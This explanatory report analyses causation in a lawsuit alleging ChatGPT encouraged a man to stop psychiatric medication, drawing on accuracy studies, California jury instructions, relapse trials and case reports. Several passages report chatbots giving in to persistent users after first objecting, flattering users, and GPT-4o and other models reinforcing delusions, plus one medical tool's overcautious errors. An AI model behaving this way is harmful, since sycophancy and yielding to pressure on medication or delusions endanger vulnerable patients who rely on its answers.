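OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT since the Oxford study, and told OPB that it had addressed some of the concerns. Newer models have generally scored better. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency patients, found that ChatGPT gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 22% with GPT-4, compared with 19% for WebMD's symptom checker and 14% for Ada, another symptom checker. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a much more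 recent test on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of 150 answers, and in 8% of high-risk cases. The cases differ too much to calculate a rate of progress, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Progress on mental health is less steady. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers the 610 conversations about mental health in OpenAI's HealthBench, 69 of them about psychiatric medication. GPT-4.1 scored 51%, GPT-5.5 scored 62% and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61%. The newest models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot also scored lower than their predecessors, by wider margins.

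Designers can also make a medical tool more cautious. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, applied a similar urgency test to a service for doctors and found that its errors tended to be overcautious. That approach has a drawback if it sends many healthy people to hospital, and a doctor can recognise an overcautious answer more easily than a patient can.

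None of this progress changes what ChatGPT told people in 2025, though it may help Rosenthal to argue that a safer design was possible.

### What the studies can show about Rosenthal's chats

The studies make some of Rosenthal's allegations more believable. They show that models name psychiatric drugs to patients, that many give in to persistent users, and that answers can be wrong because the user left something out. They cannot show that any of this happened to him. Whatever the error rate elsewhere, it won't help Rosenthal if his chats contain a clear warning that he ignored, or OpenAI if they contain a dangerous instruction.

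Rare errors can also affect many people. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 million people ask ChatGPT one health question each day and that one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. That would produce 4,000 dangerous answers a day. The allegations in a handful of lawsuits could therefore all be true even if ChatGPT's error rate were very low.

The test conditions also differed from his. Most of the researchers sent questions directly to a model, without ChatGPT's standing instructions or its memory of earlier chats. Five or ten exchanges with an invented patient are a poor guide to the risk for someone who allegedly came to depend on ChatGPT. The risk in long use could be higher or lower than the tests suggest.

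Most of the studies came out in 2026, so OpenAI could not have relied on them a year earlier, which limits what they can prove about its knowledge. The 2023 and 2024 research on drug questions and side effects is less precise but more useful for showing that OpenAI had some notice.

The pressure experiments could help either side. If Rosenthal's chats show ChatGPT objecting to his plan and then giving way, they would fit the pattern Joy and Farhan found, and his lawyers could call it a known weakness of language models. OpenAI could use the same messages to argue that he received the right advice but kept pushing until he got a different answer, which would increase his share of the fault.

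Rerunning his own conversations would be a better test than any published study. If OpenAI still has the version of the model he used, experts could restore his saved memories and the standing instructions from that time, resend his messages a few hundred times, and count how often the model supported stopping the drug. This would show whether the reply was rare or typical of the model, which matters a good deal to a design claim. The need for this test would also give a court reason to delay the destruction of GPT-4o that Winters has requested, at least until the other plaintiffs can test it.

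## Whether the advice caused the hospitalization

Rosenthal can recover damages for his hospital stay only if ChatGPT's advice helped cause it. Expert witnesses would probably disagree most on this point, because people with psychiatric illnesses relapse for many reasons, and sometimes for no reason that anyone can identify.

### What Rosenthal has to prove

California judges usually explain causation to jurors with a model instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). Under this instruction, a factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think it helped to bring about the harm. A "remote or trivial" factor is not enough, but a substantial one need not be the only cause. The judge can add the "but for" test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

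"Conduct" here means the defendant's wrongful conduct, so jurors should imagine events without that wrongdoing, rather than without ChatGPT. In a negligence claim, they should imagine that a carefully designed ChatGPT had answered Rosenthal's messages. If it would have told him to call his doctor and he would have ignored that advice, the careless answer made no difference.

General Motors made a similar argument in *Soule*, claiming that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the car's design. The California Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to a specific jury instruction on the point. OpenAI would probably ask for an instruction on whether Rosenthal would have been hospitalized anyway.

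Rosenthal must prove that ChatGPT's advice caused the hospitalization. If his evidence is only speculative, the judge must rule for OpenAI instead of letting the jury decide. Rosenthal will also need an expert witness, because the effect of stopping a psychiatric drug is beyond most jurors' experience.

Rosenthal's expert would not have to rule out every other cause. In *Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Cases* (2019), a California appeal court held that jurors could reasonably find that talcum powder had caused a woman's ovarian cancer. Her expert had considered the other known risk factors and explained why each was unlikely to be the cause. The court added that the "bare conceivability" of another cause does not defeat a claim, and that a defendant needs substantial evidence of one. OpenAI may well have such evidence, since Rosenthal was already under a doctor's care for his mental health.

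### The links in the chain

Rosenthal's account has five links, and he needs all of them.

| Link | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave the advice | Chat logs with dates and times | Deleted chats |
| The advice influenced his decision | His messages before and after it; his relatives' testimony; his record of taking medication | Nobody can observe what he would have done otherwise |
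| He changed his drugs | Pharmacy refills; leftover pills; blood tests | Collecting a drug does not prove that he took it |
| The change caused a relapse or a reaction | Expert testimony; the timing of his symptoms | Patients also relapse while taking their medication |
| The relapse or reaction led to his admission | Hospital notes | Another illness or a recreational drug |

OpenAI may have kept any chats Rosenthal deleted. A federal judge in a copyright case ordered the company to keep deleted chats, and the order applied from May to September 2025. Rosenthal reportedly began using ChatGPT in June.

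Blood tests could show whether Rosenthal stopped taking his mood stabiliser, as reported. Hospitals routinely measure levels of lithium and valproate, two common mood stabilisers, and a very low level on admission would suggest that a patient had stopped taking the drug. But the public accounts do not name Rosenthal's mood stabiliser.

Hospital notes should be good evidence of how ill Rosenthal was. Jacob Irwin's suit quotes medical records that describe "fixed beliefs" and paranoia, and puts his time in psychiatric facilities at 63 days, according to Good Morning America. Notes are less reliable on what caused a crisis. If a doctor wrote "stopped medication on ChatGPT's advice", the doctor was probably repeating what the patient or a relative said.

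The expert would also have to say how the drug change harmed Rosenthal. Stopping a drug can let the original illness return, usually over weeks or months, or cause withdrawal symptoms, which tend to begin within days. If ChatGPT suggested a new drug or dose, Rosenthal may have had a bad reaction to that instead. Any of these could explain the hospital stay, so the dates are important for telling them apart.

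The link between ChatGPT's advice and Rosenthal's decision to stop his medication is probably the weakest part of the causal claim. His history with the medication would be useful evidence. If he had taken it reliably for years and stopped soon after ChatGPT approved of stopping, its influence would look plausible. If he had stopped several times before without consulting a chatbot, OpenAI could argue that he was likely to do so again.

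Reassurance after he stopped could also have contributed to the hospitalization, because the risk of relapse rises with time off medication. A patient who restarts his medication after a week may avoid a crisis that he would have had after two months without it.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that flattery makes people stick to their decisions. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. But none of the conflicts concerned medication, and the researchers measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

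### Whether a prescriber or pharmacist came between

A patient can stop taking a drug without anyone's permission. In that part of the case, a professional would not necessarily have had a chance to intervene after ChatGPT reassured Rosenthal, though his doctor or pharmacist might have noticed that he was late for a refill.

Starting a prescription drug is different, because a clinician normally has to order it and a pharmacist has to dispense it. If ChatGPT suggested a drug and Rosenthal then persuaded a clinician to prescribe it, OpenAI could say that the clinician's decision was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), OpenAI would have to prove that:

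1. the clinician's misconduct came after its own
2. a reasonable person would consider that misconduct highly unusual
3. OpenAI had no reason to expect it
4. it led to a different kind of harm from the kind OpenAI's conduct could be expected to cause

The defence would probably fail. It is careless, but hardly extraordinary, for a busy clinician to give a patient the drug he asks for, and a bad reaction is the kind of harm one would expect from bad advice about drugs. OpenAI could not use the defence for mistakes in the hospital either, because a person who injures someone is generally also responsible for negligent medical treatment of the injury.

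A prescriber's involvement could still help OpenAI on the "but for" test. If a psychiatrist examined Rosenthal and would have prescribed the same drug without hearing about ChatGPT, its suggestion made no difference to the prescription. The prescriber's notes might show who first mentioned the drug.

Pharmacists check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, but only against the drugs they know about. Their records may not include a supplement bought online or a prescription filled elsewhere. If Rosenthal got everything from one pharmacy and still took a dangerous combination, his lawyers would have to explain why the pharmacist did not catch it.

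Rosenthal's own decision falls under comparative fault because it is not a third party's misconduct, and OpenAI has to prove comparative fault, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026).

### What relapse rates can show

Trials in which some patients stop a drug and others continue it give a rough idea of how often stopping is to blame for a relapse. The examples below are illustrations, not guesses at Rosenthal's diagnosis or drugs.

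In 2012 Stefan Leucht and colleagues pooled 65 trials of antipsychotic drugs, with almost 6,500 patients who had schizophrenia. About 64% of patients switched to a placebo relapsed within a year, compared with 27% of those who stayed on a drug. So out of 100 patients who stop, 64 relapse, and about 27 of them would have relapsed anyway. The other 37 are the excess, and they make up 37/64, or about 58%, of the relapses. The general formula for this excess share is

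1 − (risk on the drug ÷ risk off the drug).

The share is much lower for antidepressants. The ANTLER trial, published in 2021, followed 478 patients at British general practices who had taken an antidepressant for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. The formula gives 1 − 39/56, or about 30%.

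Lithium may be a closer comparison, since Rosenthal reportedly stopped a mood stabiliser. In 2004, John Geddes and colleagues pooled five trials in bipolar disorder and found average relapse rates of about 60% on a placebo and 40% on lithium.

| Drug and condition | Relapsed off the drug | Relapsed on it | Ratio | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics, schizophrenia | 64% | 27% | 2.4 | 58% |
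| Lithium, bipolar disorder | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Antidepressants, depression | 56% | 39% | 1.4 | 30% |

The ratio matters in court because an excess share above 50% requires a ratio above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court held that statistics alone could prove that a morning sickness drug had caused children's birth defects only if the drug had more than doubled the risk. A California appeals court adopted that reasoning in 2015. On the averages alone, a patient who had stopped an antipsychotic could meet the burden of proof on this link, but one who had stopped an antidepressant could not.

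But the court in the *Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Cases* allowed experts to combine weaker statistics with other evidence, including the woman's decades of heavy use and the talc particles in her tissue. A psychiatric patient's history could be more useful to an expert than any clinical trial average if, for example, he had been well on his medication for five years and had relapsed within weeks the only two times he had stopped it before.

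#### Why the excess share is only a rough guide

The 58% excess share describes the patients as a group. It does not mean that each patient's relapse was 58% due to stopping the drug. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains to judges that epidemiologists measure risk in groups and concentrate on whether something can cause a disease at all. Some patients would have stayed well for years on the drug and others would have relapsed either way, but the trial can't show which patients were in each group.

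The formula also ignores timing. Suppose a man would have relapsed in November on his medication but relapses in July because he stopped. Stopping harmed him, yet the formula counts him as someone who would have relapsed within the year anyway. The ANTLER researchers also compared how quickly the two groups relapsed, and by that measure the risk was 2.06 times as high for those who stopped. Putting 2.06 into the formula gives an excess share of about 51%. The same trial can therefore produce a figure above or below the legal threshold, and OpenAI's expert and Rosenthal's would each have a respectable reason for their choice. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticised the doubling rule on these grounds in 1999, and the talc court listed his article among several criticisms of the rule.

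Trial patients also stop their medication under better conditions than someone acting alone. The ANTLER patients took up to two months to reduce their dose, and researchers kept in touch with them. Studies of lithium suggest that patients who stop abruptly relapse sooner than those who taper. If ChatGPT approved of an abrupt stop, the trial averages may understate the danger.

The harm Rosenthal alleges is a hospital stay, and most relapses don't lead to one. Leucht and colleagues found that 26% of patients on a placebo went back into hospital, compared with 10% on a drug. The excess share is about 62%, close to the figure for relapse. ANTLER's patients mostly had milder illness, so their relapses are weak evidence about who ends up in hospital.

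The excess share covers only the link between stopping the drug and relapsing. Suppose an expert puts the probability that stopping caused the relapse at 58%, and the jury thinks it 70% likely that ChatGPT's reassurance led the man to stop. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.58 × 0.70, or about 41%. That is below 50%, so he would lose even though each link is more likely than not. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, but OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to stress how many separate things have to be true.

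### The bromide poisoning case

Doctors in Seattle described a much clearer causal chain in the *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he became more paranoid, began to see and hear things that were not there, and tried to leave. The doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

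He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He received fluids and an antipsychotic and spent three weeks in hospital. Two weeks after he left, he was still well without the antipsychotic.

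The medical evidence that bromide made him ill is about as strong as it could be. A laboratory measured the bromide, his symptoms were typical of bromide poisoning, and they went away as the bromide left his body. A blood test can't show in the same way that stopping a psychiatric drug caused a relapse, because it can only show that the drug is absent.

The evidence about the advice was weak because the doctors never saw the man's chats. They could not tell whether ChatGPT had recommended bromide as food or had mentioned it as a substitute for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Rosenthal's lawyers, by contrast, should have plenty of evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but much less certainty about its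 effect on him.

### Whether conversation alone can worsen psychosis or mania

Chatbots might also harm people without any change in medication, by encouraging delusions or keeping them awake. Public accounts of Rosenthal's complaint do not include this theory of causation, although he reportedly says that he came to depend on ChatGPT. If he pleads it, he could argue that the conversations contributed to his crisis even if the drugs did not.

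In late 2025, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, who had access to a patient's chat logs, published a case report about her. The patient, a 26-year-old woman taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, had never had psychosis or mania. After about a day and a half without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. ChatGPT first replied that this was impossible, but later encouraged the idea and told her, "You're not crazy." She was hospitalized with delusions and recovered on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after stopping the antipsychotic, resuming the stimulant and losing sleep again, she was readmitted.

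Her chats with ChatGPT were plainly part of her delusion. But lack of sleep and stimulants can each bring on psychosis on their own, and her doctors acknowledged that a single case isn't enough to separate their effects from those of the chats. Rosenthal, too, reportedly had a history of attention deficit and depression, so an expert on either side might cite her case, though it is not known whether he took similar drugs.

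Danish researchers searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one region for mentions of chatbots in notes written up to June 2025. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because few clinicians at the time asked patients about chatbots. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient discussed his delusions with ChatGPT does not show that this made him worse. The researchers also found patients who had used chatbots for company or to understand their illness.

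In the 2025 study that introduced Psychosis-bench, other researchers tested each of eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which an invented user becomes steadily more delusional over 12 messages. On a scale from 0 (the model challenged the delusion) to 2 (the model reinforced it), the average score was 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion, which is probably more like real life.

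That experiment shows that models will go along with a delusion, but it had no human participants, so it cannot show that this makes anyone ill. A direct test would mean assigning people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve. The evidence makes the theory plausible but is too limited to estimate how much a chatbot raises the risk, and an expert would have no trials comparable to those of antipsychotics to rely on.

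Some plaintiffs can instead compare their own condition at different times. John Jacquez, who has schizoaffective disorder, says that he was stable from 2019 to 2024 and began to doubt his delusions when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, according to Dupré's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years Says ChatGPT Sent*. Improvement after a suspected cause goes away is useful evidence, although psychotic episodes also end for other reasons.

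### Whether the illness came first

OpenAI's best argument on causation may be that Rosenthal was already becoming ill when he asked about his medication. A person entering a manic episode often sleeps less, talks more and feels unusually well. He may stay up writing to a chatbot and also decide he no longer needs his drugs. On this account, the illness led Rosenthal both to consult ChatGPT and to stop taking his medication, and he would have gone into hospital even if ChatGPT had given perfect answers.

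The argument does not depend on anything unusual about Rosenthal. Many people with mania do not realise that they are ill, which is a common reason for refusing treatment. It would also explain why several people in the related suits were using ChatGPT so heavily just before a crisis.

Dates are the best way to test whether the advice caused the hospitalization. A hypothetical patient collects his pills every month and sends messages only in the daytime. On 1 August he asks ChatGPT about stopping the pills, and he takes his last dose two days later. He starts writing at four in the morning in late August and goes into hospital in September. That order favours the advice as a cause. If the early-morning messages had begun in June, with long and excited plans, and he had asked about stopping only in July, the illness would probably have come first. Phone data, bank statements and relatives'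 recollections could fill gaps in the timeline. Rosenthal reportedly started by writing poetry with ChatGPT, which isn't in itself a sign of illness, but the times of those messages could show how well he was sleeping.

Arguing that Rosenthal was already ill carries a risk for OpenAI, because the company would have to point to signs in the same messages that ChatGPT had received. The clearer the signs, the stronger his case that a carefully designed chatbot would have urged him to get help instead of reassuring him. He would then need to show that earlier treatment would probably have kept him out of hospital, which is a more modest claim than that ChatGPT made him ill.

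Both accounts could be partly true. A mild episode might have led Rosenthal to doubt his medication, and ChatGPT's approval might then have made the episode severe. Michael Lines similarly alleges that ChatGPT escalated a manic episode he was already having into a delusion lasting weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*.

In California negligence cases, a defendant cannot escape responsibility just because another "person, condition, or event" was also a substantial factor in causing the harm (Judicial Council of California, 2026). The "but for" test does not apply when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. Rosenthal would have difficulty using that exception if his illness led him to stop the drug, because the two causes would not be independent.

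Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3927. Aggravation of Preexisting Condition or Disability* (2025), jurors award a plaintiff nothing for a condition he had before the defendant's conduct, but must compensate him for any worsening that conduct caused. If Rosenthal would have spent five days in hospital anyway and the advice extended his stay to 25, OpenAI would be liable for the other 20. His doctors would have to estimate roughly how long the milder episode would have lasted, since they could not know exactly.
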